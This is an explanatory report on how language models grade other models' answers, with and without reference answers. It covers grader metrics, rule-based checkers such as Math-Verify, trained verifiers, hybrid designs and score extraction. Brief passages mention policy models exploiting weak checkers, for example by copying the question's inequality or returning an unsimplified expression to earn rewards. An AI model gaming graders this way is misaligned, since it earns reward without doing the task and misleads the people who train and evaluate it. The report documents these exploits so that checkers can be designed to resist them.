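# Grading single responses with and without a reference answer

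## What the two kinds of grader see and how they are tested

A language model can grade another language model's responses. The grader receives a question and a response, and returns a score or a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". In some set-ups it also receives a reference answer, which somebody has supplied as a correct or at least acceptable answer to the question.

*VerifyBench* (2025), by Yan, Jiang and colleagues, is a test set of model responses with human verdicts attached. One of its questions is "How many positive and negative integers is 12 a multiple of?", and the reference answer is 12. The response lists the pairs of numbers that multiply to 12, counts six positive divisors and six negative ones, and then gives 6 as its final answer. The human verdict on this response is "wrong".

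A grader with the reference answer compares the 6 at the end of the response with the 12 in the reference and rejects the response because they differ. It can do this with almost no understanding of divisors. A grader without the reference has to work out whether 6 is right, either by counting the divisors itself or by following the working to the last line and noticing that six and six make twelve. If it does neither carefully, it may well accept the response, because the solution is tidy and every step but the last is sound.

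In symbols, with q for the question, r for the response and a for the reference answer:

- a reference-free grader computes R(q, r);
- a reference-guided grader computes R(q, a, r).

The notation follows Yan and colleagues, except that it uses a in place of their "gt", for ground truth. R may be a language model, a set of fixed program rules, or a combination of the two. If R returns a number, a threshold turns it into a verdict.

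The two graders usually differ in their instructions as well as in the one input shown in the formulas. Yan and colleagues tell their reference-guided grader to check only whether the two final results agree, to ignore errors in the working, and not to verify the answer on its own. They tell their reference-free grader to analyse the problem and decide whether the response is correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) likewise tell the reference-guided grader that the reference is always correct and that it should begin by comparing the response with it. An experiment that removes the reference answer therefore changes the grader's task as well as the information it has.

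### Critique first, then the score

In both of their prompts, Yan and colleagues ask the grader to write an analysis and then give its verdict on the last line, as "Final Judgment: Yes/No". This is critique-then-score grading, in which the grader writes an assessment of the response before giving a verdict or a number. The order matters because a language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so an assessment can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

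According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a critique can end in a score for one response ("3 out of 5") or a preference between two. Reward models supply the training signal in reinforcement learning, and older ones mostly return a number without a written critique.

Studies also differ in how much they let the grader write. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in a different benchmark also named *VerifyBench*, ran their graders once with a limit of 8 tokens (word pieces) and once with a limit of about 4,000. Eight tokens are enough for little more than "correct" or "incorrect", and several models that normally reason before they answer produced no valid verdict under that limit. Krumdick and colleagues let each grader reason, sampled five separate critiques per response and took the majority verdict.

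### Grading one response is not choosing between two

Much of the research on model graders concerns pairwise grading, in which the grader reads two responses to one question and picks the better one. In single grading, the subject of this report, the grader judges one response in absolute terms. Good results on pairwise grading are weaker evidence about single grading than one might expect.

The standard accuracy formula for pairs is the share of cases in which R(q, better response) exceeds R(q, worse response). For single responses, it is the share in which the grader's verdict equals the human label. A grader that gives a correct response 9 out of 10 and a wrong one 8 ranks the pair correctly, but with a pass mark of 5 it also accepts the wrong answer. The pairwise formula doesn't penalise scores that are all too high. *V1* (2026) reports that models that score solutions in isolation have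 this fault, over-scoring plausible but wrong solutions.

The make-up of the test also affects how often graders agree with human experts. Krumdick and colleagues built each pair from one correct and one incorrect response, so a grader can use the contrast between the two and never has to judge two wrong answers. Graders agreed with the human experts more on pairs than on single responses. The researchers expected this result and warn against taking it as proof that one set-up is better.

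*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it keeps the grader and the material fixed. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses without a reference answer, both by scoring each response separately from 0 to 100 and by choosing between the two directly. The separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, while the direct choices tied in 3.9%. With a tie counted as half right, the separate scores agreed with the stored quality labels 60.5% of the time and the direct choices 80.6%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary response against a deliberately unhelpful one. GPT-5 could detect a difference between many of the responses it scored equally. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the labels did not, its direct choice was right 78.5% of the time.

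So many ties are a serious defect when the goal is to select the best of several responses, but not necessarily when grading correctness, since two correct answers to the same arithmetic question should get the same mark.

Choosing between two responses can also be less reliable than scoring each one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave competing responses average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, with no statistically significant difference between the two sides. The same models still picked winners when asked to choose, but the winner was unstable on many of these near-equal questions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested distractor features, which are surface traits that a grader happens to favour. These features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. A pairwise result can therefore overstate or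 understate how well a model grades single responses, and it is hard to know in advance which it will do.

### Where the verdicts go

One use of graders is scoring benchmarks. A model answers a fixed list of questions, a grader marks each answer, and the model's result is the share of accepted answers or the average score. Krumdick and colleagues name MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench among the well-known benchmarks that rely on a model as judge.

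The other use is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on questions with stored reference answers. The model writes several responses to each question, the grader compares each response with the reference, and a match earns a reward. An update then makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the process repeats with the next questions. In the training runs of Yan and colleagues, the model wrote 16 responses per question, and the update depended on how each response's reward compared with those of the other 15. According to the same paper, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used fixed rules as the grader, and those of Seed1.5-Thinking used a model.

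Single grading suits this loop because sixteen responses need only 16 gradings, while comparing every pair would take 120. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends single scores for such training because they are efficient, but warns that a score is only a relative signal until someone has checked its calibration. Some graders are meant for both marking benchmarks and supplying rewards, such as the model presented in *CompassVerifier* (2025).

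### Measuring a grader

To test a grader, researchers collect responses, have people label each as correct or wrong, and compare the grader's verdicts with the labels. A grader can fail in two ways. False acceptance is marking a wrong response as correct, and false rejection is marking a correct response as wrong. (Many papers write "false positive" and "false negative".)

The table shows two invented graders marking the same 100 responses, of which 60 are correct and 40 wrong.

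| | How to compute it | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted | count | 57 | 48 |
| Correct responses rejected | count | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong responses accepted | count | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong responses rejected | count | 28 | 37 |
| Accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all responses | 85% | 85% |
| Precision | correct responses accepted ÷ all accepted | 82.6% | 94.1% |
| Recall | correct responses accepted ÷ all correct | 95% | 80% |
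| False acceptance rate | wrong responses accepted ÷ all wrong | 30% | 7.5% |
| False rejection rate | correct responses rejected ÷ all correct | 5% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of wrong responses rejected | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Both graders make 15 mistakes, so they have the same accuracy, but the lenient one accepts nearly a third of the wrong responses and the strict one rejects a fifth of the correct ones. On a benchmark, a model with a true score of 60% would score 69% under the lenient grader and 51% under the strict one. In training, the lenient grader would reward 12 wrong responses, and the strict grader would withhold the reward from 12 correct ones.

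Real graders show the same thing. In the mathematics part of their benchmark, Li and colleagues gave the graders the full response and the 8-token limit. xVerify-3B-Ia, a small model trained specifically to check answers, was 81.28% accurate, and the general model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was 80.98% accurate. Recall was 56.91% for xVerify and 76.24% for Qwen. Since their accuracy was so close, Qwen must also have accepted more wrong answers. In chemistry, however, Qwen's recall was 61.81% and xVerify's was 96.21%, so the mathematics results don't show that Qwen is lenient in general.

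Cohen's kappa needs a little more explanation. It asks how far the grader's agreement with the labels exceeds what chance alone would produce. Writing o for the observed agreement and e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

For the lenient grader, o is 0.85. It accepts 69% of responses and 60% are correct, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.69 × 0.60 + 0.31 × 0.40 = 0.538. κ is therefore 0.312 / 0.462, or about 0.68. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A grader that accepted everything in this table would have an accuracy of 60%, a balanced accuracy of 50% and a κ of 0. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) treats values above 0.8 as strong and above 0.6 as moderate, but notes that opinions vary.

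For graders that return numbers, researchers often report correlation with human scores instead. But correlation ignores a constant offset. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the example of a grader that marks everything 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with the human scores but a kappa of only 0.45.

Accuracy, precision and kappa all depend on the share of correct responses in the test, and the two graders tied at 85% accuracy only because of the particular mix they were given. If their error rates stay the same but the test has 20 correct and 80 wrong responses, the lenient grader's accuracy falls to 75% and the strict grader's rises to 90%. Precision drops to 44% for the lenient grader and 73% for the strict one, and the lenient grader's kappa drops to 0.45. Balanced accuracy stays the same for both.

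Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue from this that balanced accuracy is the right measure for choosing a grader whose job is to compare models. If x is the true share of correct responses, the share that the grader accepts is

recall × x + false acceptance rate × (1 − x).

The measured gap between two models is therefore the true gap multiplied by (recall − false acceptance rate), which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. This factor is 0.65 for the lenient grader and 0.725 for the strict one, so a true lead of 10 points is measured as 6.5 or 7.25 points. The argument assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on every model's responses. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when a grader favours responses from itself or from related models. The argument is also less conclusive for reinforcement learning, because false acceptances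 and false rejections may differ in the harm they do, and a single average does not show which kind of error a grader makes.

The share of correct responses varies considerably between tests. The main test set of Yan and colleagues has 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong responses, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal. Their harder set has 291 correct and 709 wrong responses, so a program that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 70.9%. An accuracy in the low seventies is therefore poor on the harder set, though it would show modest skill on the main set.

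The labels also differ in what they count as correct. Krumdick and colleagues' experts marked a response wrong if any intermediate step disagreed with the reference, even when the final answer matched. Each response received three annotations, and the researchers dropped the 14% of cases that stayed ambiguous. Yan and colleagues' reference-guided prompt has the grader ignore the working. Accepting a right answer reached by faulty steps would therefore be a false acceptance under Krumdick and colleagues' labels but a correct verdict under Yan and colleagues'.

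## How a grader checks a response against a reference answer

If the reference answer is short and definite, a reference-guided grader only has to decide whether the final answer in the response means the same thing. A grader that does this and nothing else is an equivalence checker, although many papers call it a verifier. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the task as one function inside another:

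E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

The inner function, ε, finds the final answer by scoring every candidate answer in the response for how well it suits the question and keeping the one with the highest score. The outer function, ψ, converts that answer and the reference to a common form and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For mathematics, ψ repairs small syntax errors, unifies the notation, simplifies the algebra and makes the units consistent. For ordinary language, it computes a similarity score and accepts the answer if the score is at or above a threshold. If an answer mixes formulas and words, every part has to match.

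A checker finds the answer in the response, normalises its notation, parses it, compares it with the reference and returns a verdict. An error at any of these steps usually makes the checker reject a correct response.

### Where the steps fail

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, included 1,324 hard mathematics problems, and a program graded the answers with fixed rules. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists errors the program made at each step.

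The program looked for a sentence beginning "Final answer is". If a response ended with "So it's 1/9", the program found no answer. It also missed answers inside \boxed{}, a LaTeX typesetting command that many models use to mark their final result. It misread some of the answers it did find. It reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0, and it couldn't read 100%, a matrix or a union of two intervals. It read other answers correctly but failed to match equivalent forms, such as 1/3 and 0.333333, or "k = 1" and 1.

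Hugging Face replaced the program, whose scores had depended on copying a sentence format as well as on mathematics, and regraded all 3,751 models. The average score rose by 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for the DeepSeek models. DeepSeek's scores rose so much because its models usually put their answers in boxes.

Finding the answer is harder in the long responses of reasoning models, which contain intermediate results and corrections. The release notes for Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the replacement program, describe a bug in an early version. If a response boxed 1 and then replaced it with a boxed 2, the program read both numbers together as the answer. It would have rejected that response when the reference answer was 2, even though the response was correct.

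The last step can also fail. A language model acting as checker may write a reply with no recognisable verdict, and a program may crash or run out of time. By default, Math-Verify logs its internal errors without stopping, so an error can look like an ordinary mismatch.

### Inside a rule-based checker

A rule-based checker follows fixed rules written in code. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* searches the response with a list of text patterns, ordered from the most specific answer format to the loosest. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first. It keeps the first match that it can convert into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra.

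Before the conversion, the program cleans up the notation. It removes spacing and styling commands, turns the malformed "frac13" into 1/3, 10% into 0.1 and "10 cm" into 10, and keeps only the value from "x = 1". A formal grammar then turns the cleaned text into a SymPy expression. The comparison depends on the type of answer:

| Type of answer | Test | Example of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Same text after cleaning, or same SymPy structure | a + b and b + a |
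| Number | Equal within a set precision | 1/3 and 0.333333 |
| Algebraic expression | The difference simplifies to zero | (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 |
| Equation or inequality | Same normalised form, even if flipped | a ≤ b and b ≥ a |
| Finite set | Same elements | {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| Interval | Endpoints equal within a set precision | (0, 1/2) and (0, 0.5) |
| Matrix | Same shape and matching entries | Two matrices that differ only in writing 1/2 or 0.5 |

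Users can set the numerical precision of the comparison. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, a wrapper around Math-Verify, rounds to six decimal places by default, so 1/3 matches 0.333333 but not 0.333. When reference answers contain decimals, Hugging Face advises users to set the precision to suit those answers.

Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. This rule stops a model from earning the mark by copying the inequality from a question that asks for its solution. Users can switch the rule off. For training, Hugging Face recommends turning off the repair of malformed operators such as "frac13", so that a model earns rewards only for valid LaTeX. The same program can therefore mark a response correct on a benchmark and wrong in training.

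### Three pairs of answers

Suppose the reference is 1/2 and the response gives 0.5. The text and the SymPy structure differ, but the answers have the same value in the numerical test, so the rules are enough to match them. The match would be wrong only if the question had asked for a fraction.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two pairs that are harder to grade. One is 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle. A checker that drops the degree sign compares 0.5π, or about 1.571, with 90 and rejects the response. A rule that converts degrees to radians would fix this, but only if the response includes the degree sign. If the response just says 90, the grader has to look at the question. The answer is right if the question asks for an angle in degrees, and wrong if it asks for the length of an arc that measures 0.5π.

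The other pair is "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A checker that reduces "10 cm" to 10 will also compare 3 with 180 and reject a correct response. It would also accept "3 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours", which is worse, because false acceptances are otherwise rare in rule-based checkers. A table of unit conversions solves both problems for the units it contains, but it doesn't help when the response leaves the unit out. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) describes a question that asks for a torque in newton metres, where the reference is 6.79 Nm and the response gives 6.79. The paper counts the response as correct because the question has already fixed the unit.

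### Asking a language model instead

A model-based checker is a language model that compares the response's answer with the reference answer. Its prompt usually includes the question, an explanation of what counts as agreement, and an instruction to give the verdict in a fixed form.

Many prompts, including the one by Yan and colleagues, also instruct the model not to solve the problem again. A checker that relies on its own solution is grading without the reference, and if that solution is wrong, it may reject a response that agrees with the reference. Solving the problem also takes far more text than comparing two short answers. Some calculation is still necessary, because Huang and colleagues found many answers that fixed rules fail to match and that need complicated transformations to show they are equivalent to the reference.

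The checker is given the question, even though it isn't supposed to solve it, because the question often determines what counts as the same answer, as with the angle and the torque. *CompassVerifier* gives the example of a task that says "simplify this expression". An unsimplified formula is wrong there even though it is mathematically equal to the reference, because otherwise a model could pass by returning the original expression unchanged. If a question asks for only one answer and the reference lists several valid ones, a response that gives any of them is correct. Zhao and colleagues use the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact computation but may both be acceptable in an applied problem where rounding π is normal.

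The accuracy of general-purpose models depends on how the prompt explains the task. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, tested several checkers with two prompts on the harder of Yan and colleagues' two test sets. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct was 88.7% accurate with one prompt and 75.4% with the other. *CompassVerifier* reports that no single prompt worked for all its datasets, and that a Chinese question set needed a special prompt in Chinese. This is one reason to train a model specifically to check answers. Another is that a small trained model can replace a large general one, which is cheaper.

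### Training a model to check

Trained checkers differ mainly in whether they write reasoning before the verdict. xVerify reads the whole response and returns only a one-token label.

To train it, Chen and colleagues collected responses by 19 models to questions from 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, with two different prompts. People checked every label in the test sets, but in the training set they checked only the labels for harder mathematics problems and those where GPT-4o's two labels differed. To vary how answers were written, the researchers renumbered multiple-choice options, added irrelevant options, had GPT-4o write three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical reference answer, and used more than 1,000 patterns to reword final sentences, for example changing "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B". They used the resulting 43,204 training examples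 to train 14 models from five families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in one pass over the data. They trained with QLoRA, which saves memory by keeping the original model frozen in compressed form and training a small set of extra weights.

xVerify learned its task in a narrow form. In tests by the developers of *CompassVerifier*, it failed completely to follow instructions when they replaced its own prompt with another.

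CompassVerifier's training data started from more than 1.3 million responses by over 50 models, which its developers filtered in stages:

- Three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, judged each response without reasoning. If they all agreed, the developers discarded the response as too easy. In some mathematics datasets Math-Verify had a vote too.
- The larger model DeepSeek-V3 judged the remaining responses several times, with reasoning and with different prompts. If its verdicts agreed, the response went into the training pool.
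- People labelled the responses that were still in dispute, and most of the valuable ones went into the test set, VerifierBench.

The training labels therefore come largely from DeepSeek-V3, and the developers allowed for mistakes in them. Experts checked 5,000 labelled examples and recorded why the models had made mistakes. A clustering program grouped these reasons into more than 20 types of error, and the developers wrote a template for each type to guide how new examples were produced. They also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite reference formulas in one to three equivalent forms, which an algebra program checked. They varied the prompts so the checker would not depend on one wording, and cut off parts of the reasoning in some long responses to help it handle long responses more reliably.

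The filtered data seem to matter more than these additions. On VerifierBench, the 7-billion-parameter version was 84.0% accurate without the extra formulas and error templates, and 87.5% accurate with both. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of about the same size, was 57.9% accurate.

CompassVerifier also has a third label, "invalid", for faulty questions and for responses that break off, repeat endlessly or refuse to answer. Its developers argue that such responses should be handled separately during training, because a model may learn to exploit a checker that mishandles them. CompassVerifier can give its verdict directly, but in some tests by Zheng and colleagues it wrote an average of 160 to 210 tokens.

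General-Verifier, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, always reasons before giving its verdict. It is one of several small checkers that, according to *CompassVerifier*, learned the task from larger models' outputs, a method called distillation.

SCI-Verifier, which Zheng and colleagues built for scientific questions, also reasons first, but its training keeps the reasoning short. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a small model learns to imitate assessments written by large models. The researchers kept only concise, useful assessments, and when a model produced a long chain of thought before its answer, they kept only the closing summary. Training on the complete chains made outputs much longer without improving accuracy. Zheng and colleagues conclude that comparing answers needs only brief reasoning, unlike solving the original problem.

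The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward for each verdict that agrees with the label. The researchers balanced the correct and wrong responses, because otherwise the checker could do well by guessing the more common label. They also added a penalty for length. If an assessment has n tokens, L is the permitted length and B is a buffer beyond it, then the penalty is

- 0 if n ≤ L;
- −λ × (n − L) / B if L < n ≤ L + B;
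- −∞ if n > L + B.

λ sets how severe the penalty is. With invented values of L = 800, B = 200 and λ = 1, an assessment of 900 tokens would lose half a point and one of 1,000 tokens a whole point. The infinite penalty in the last line can't be applied literally, because the method compares each reward with the average over several assessments of the same response, and an infinite value would make that average meaningless. Presumably the program uses a large finite number or drops the assessment.

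Combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning gave the best results. Fine-tuning alone gave fairly good results, but reinforcement learning alone on the untrained base model gave poor ones. On SCI-VerifyBench, the researchers' own test set, the finished 8-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 491 tokens per check, while the much larger general model Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote about 4,600.

Zheng and colleagues' method of producing differently written answers is open to question. They prompted models to rewrite reference answers in equivalent forms, but some of the sample rewrites in the prompts aren't equivalent. For example, the samples for a reaction temperature of 80 °C include "room temperature" and "ice bath". Five models then screened the results, and the researchers discarded the obvious failures. A bad rewrite does no harm if it is labelled "wrong", and may even be a useful example.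 But models rather than people labelled most of the training set, so its quality depends a good deal on whether they labelled the bad rewrites as wrong.

### Rules first, then a model

A grader can combine rules with a language model. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid checker, the rule-based Math-Verify checks every response first, and a language model then judges only the responses that Math-Verify rejects.

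This is because rules are more reliable when they accept an answer than when they reject one. Two expressions that SymPy can reduce to the same form are almost certainly equal, and more than 99% of the rules' acceptances were right in tests on mathematics. A rejection may only mean that the rules didn't cover the notation.

Suppose, for example, that the rules accept 1,000 of 2,000 responses, and 995 of these are correct. Of the 1,000 responses the rules reject, 160 are also correct. Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on responses that rules had rejected. On average, it accepted 59% of the correct ones, and 79% of the responses it accepted were correct. At these rates, the model would accept another 94 correct responses and 25 wrong ones.

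| | Rules alone | Rules, then model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,000 | 1,119 |
| Accepted and correct | 995 | 1,089 |
| Precision | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| Recall | 86.1% | 94.3% |

Precision stays high because only a small share of acceptances come from the model. In tests, the hybrid checker kept precision above 98% and raised recall by about three points. It also had an advantage over the model alone, because a small model's reasoning sometimes leads to a wrong verdict on easy cases, and the rules settle most of these before they reach the model.

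A response passes if either the rules or the model accepts it, so the order of the two checks doesn't change which responses pass, provided the model gives the same verdicts each time. Running the rules first mainly saves money, because they cost almost nothing and make many model calls unnecessary.

The hybrid design offers little protection against wrong responses that the model mistakenly accepts. The rules reject nearly all wrong responses, but rejected responses then go to the model, and the hybrid accepts any that the model accepts. In subjects where the rules miss more correct answers, the model supplies a larger share of the acceptances, so the hybrid's precision is closer to the model's own.

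### Turning errors into rules

Writing rules by hand is slow, and a trained model's criteria are hard to inspect or change. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues presented AutoVerifier, an attempt to have a language model write the rules based on a checker's mistakes.

It starts with a general model, GPT-5.4-Mini, and 5,000 labelled examples. The program runs the checker on all of them, collects the verdicts that disagree with the labels and groups them by type of answer and type of error. The stronger model GPT-5.5 then drafts a "rule card" for each recurring error. The card states when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to leave the case alone, with examples that the rule should and shouldn't cover. If the comparison can be exact, GPT-5.5 turns the card into code. If it needs judgement, the card is added to GPT-5.4-Mini's prompt as guidance.

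New code must pass four tests. It must give the right verdict on its supporting examples, and either the right verdict or none on similar-looking counterexamples. It must also decide cases that existing code doesn't, and cause no new errors on the full set of 5,000. The formal objective is to decide as many of the supporting examples as possible while making no errors on the labelled data.

One correction concerned genotypes, where capital and lowercase letters mean different things. The reference was AaCCRr and the response gave AaCCrr. Converting both to lowercase, which is harmless in most short answers, made them identical. The new rule keeps the capitals in such identifiers and rejects the response if the complete identifiers differ. If the reference identifier appears anywhere in the response, the rule makes no decision.

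This last option is the main difference from the hybrid checker. Each piece of code can return "correct", "incorrect" or no decision, so AutoVerifier can reject a response without consulting the model when it has recognised both answers and found a definite difference. GPT-5.4-Mini judges only the cases that all the code leaves undecided. After ten rounds, the researchers froze the code and the prompt and ran them on four test sets. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the average, or macro accuracy, gives each test set equal weight:

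| Test set | Original prompt | Revised prompt | Revised prompt and code | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | 96.30 | 96.20 | 96.75 | 96.60 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 90.29 | 90.49 | 92.43 | 91.90 |
| SCI-VerifyBench | 86.76 | 86.80 | 89.92 | 89.70 |
| VerifierBench | 90.77 | 91.66 | 93.11 | 93.01 |
| Average | 91.03 | 91.29 | 93.05 | – |

The two VerifyBench sets come from Yan and colleagues. Among the competing checkers, SCI-Verifier did best on VerifierBench, and CoSineVerifier, which can run calculations and convert units, did best on the other three sets.

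AutoVerifier leads the best existing checker by only 0.10 to 0.53 points, or roughly three to six responses per test set, so the table doesn't support Zhao and colleagues' claim that it wins "by a large margin". Adding the code to the same model and prompt gives a more convincing gain, which averages 1.76 points and is statistically significant on all four sets. The revised prompt contributes only 0.26 points. The code decided 32% of the 8,295 test cases without calling the model. Its verdicts always matched the labels and corrected 149 of the model's errors.

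The researchers also examined 80 of the remaining disagreements between AutoVerifier and the labels. Fifty-three involved ambiguous cases or problems with the labels, and 27 were errors by AutoVerifier. Differences of a few tenths of a point between the best checkers may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the checkers.

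## How a grader works without a reference answer, and what theory predicts

A grader without a reference answer has to find out whether the response is right, while a grader with one mostly has to handle differences in notation. In the earlier example about the divisors of 12, the reference-free grader could solve the question and compare answers, or check the working. It could also apply written criteria, such as "counts the negative divisors too", which the response would pass even though its final answer is 6 instead of 12. Or it could go by plausibility and accept the response because it looks like correct solutions usually do.

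### Ways to reach a verdict

Solving works only if the grader can solve the question, and it takes about as much work as answering. Checking can take far less. For example, a grader can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, without having to find them. But the grader can only check steps that the response shows, and a response that starts from a misreading of the question may contain no wrong steps after that. A proof has no single final answer to compare, so grading one is mostly checking its steps.

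Criteria suit tasks that have no answer to compute. A prompt in *J-Zero* (2026), written for choosing between two responses, has the grader first sort each question by domain. For mathematics, the grader must work out the answer, and for writing, it checks the stated constraints, such as form, length and tone. A criterion can also contain part of the answer. For example, the criterion "Warns that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy" gives the grader a fact it may have lacked, so a grader with such detailed criteria is close to having a reference.

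Prompts rarely specify a grading method, so researchers have to look at what graders do. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models grade each other's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions without a reference. In the critiques they examined, the graders tended to solve the question themselves and compare the response with their own solution. Another model then searched the critiques for mistakes in the grader's solution. On hard problems, it found such mistakes in 39.1% of the cases where a grader had rejected a correct response, so they could explain many of the false rejections, but not most.

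The same experiments suggest that graders are also influenced by how plausible a solution looks. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' solutions often contain contradictions, which are easy to spot. A strong model tends to carry an early mistake through consistently, and the result reads well. Part of the difference may also arise because strong models make their mistakes on questions that the grader can't solve either.

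### Making a substitute reference

If a grader solves the question while reading the response, a mistake in the response can lead it to make the same mistake. *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an older remedy in which the grader first answers the question in a separate call, without seeing the response. That answer then serves as the reference in the grading prompt.

This makes grading depend directly on the ability to answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that, with ordinary prompts, how well most models answered questions was only weakly related to how well they judged answers, and that the relation was stronger when models used their own answers as references. Zhou and colleagues found a strong relation even with ordinary prompts, at least when they averaged over all problems. The relation was much weaker on hard problems, and in mathematics the graders' balanced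 accuracy levelled off at around 65% however capable they were.

The substitute can also be the most common of several sampled answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. A small sample may miss the answer the model gives most often, or that answer may be wrong. More samples help only with the first problem.

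RevisEval, the method of Zhang and colleagues, builds the substitute from the response. A model rewrites the response to improve it on a stated criterion, such as fluency, and the grader scores the original with the rewrite beside it. With k for the criterion and a* for the rewrite,

a* = revise(q, r, k), and the score is R(q, a*, r), with k in the prompt.

The argument for using a rewrite of the response as the reference is that an open-ended task has many good answers, and one that has nothing in common with the response shows the grader little about the response's faults. One example asks for an ending to a story about a small cousin eating an apple. In the response, the boy drops some apples and begins to "throw them back up". Its human score was 3.8. GPT-4 gave it 1 without a reference, and 1 again when the reference was a human-written ending in which the boy chokes at a party. When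 the reference was a rewrite that kept the dropped apples and repaired the sentences, GPT-4 gave the response a 3.

RevisEval modestly raised the average rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores, from 0.321 without a reference to 0.343, across summaries, translations, descriptions of data and story endings. About two-thirds of the gain came from translation, and descriptions of data showed none. RevisEval needs two calls to the model, but the extra computation doesn't seem to explain its advantage, because in pairwise tests it was 1 to 4 points more accurate than the majority verdict of three reference-free runs.

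For questions with one right answer, a rewrite can repeat the response's mistake. If the reviser overlooks the slip from twelve to 6, the rewrite will also end in 6 and will seem to confirm the response. An answer written before its writer sees the response can't copy the mistake. The only evidence from Zhang and colleagues close to this point comes from pairwise comparisons. On LLMBar, a test of precise instruction-following, GPT-4's separate answer worked slightly better as a reference than a rewrite did (79.9% against 79.0%).

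### Reading off a score

If the verdict is a number, a program usually reads it from the end of the critique. With a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the grader reasons step by step and then writes a line with "Score:" and an integer from 1 to 10. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same response can therefore get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next.

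Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how consistently models rate the same response. They took 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected. Twelve models rated each response ten times without a reference, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Even the most consistent models, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave their most frequent score for a response only 70–80% of the time. Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B, a model built for judging, did so 40–50% of the time.

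The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. Preferred responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, and Qwen2.5 70B and Selene rated even the rejected ones between 7 and 8 on average. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% were ties. The ten-point scale cut ties to 27.1% but raised the share of pairs in the wrong order from 7.4% to 11.7%, so some of the pairs tied on the five-point scale were evidently ones the model would put in the wrong order on a finer scale.

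Their remedy is to skip the random draw and read the score from the model's internal signals. They tried three versions:

- The weighted rating multiplies each possible rating by its probability and adds up the results. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.4 and 9 a probability of 0.1, the score is 7.6. Another response might get 6 with probability 0.3, 7 with 0.6 and 8 with 0.1, which makes 6.8. The likeliest rating is 7 for both, so the weighted rating separates two responses that would otherwise tie.
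- The second version asks whether the response is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score.
- A probe is a small classifier that predicts quality from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. Probes need training data, such as pairs of better and worse responses.

The table gives the main averages. The first figure in each cell is the share of pairs in which the better response got the higher score, with ties in the written ratings broken at random. The second is the correlation with ratings by people or GPT-4.

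| Grader | Written rating, 1–10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% / 0.63 | 82% / 0.64 | 74% / 0.52 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% / 0.61 | 80% / 0.60 | 75% / 0.53 | – |
| Phi-4 | 74% / 0.59 | 80% / 0.59 | 76% / 0.52 | 80% / 0.46 |
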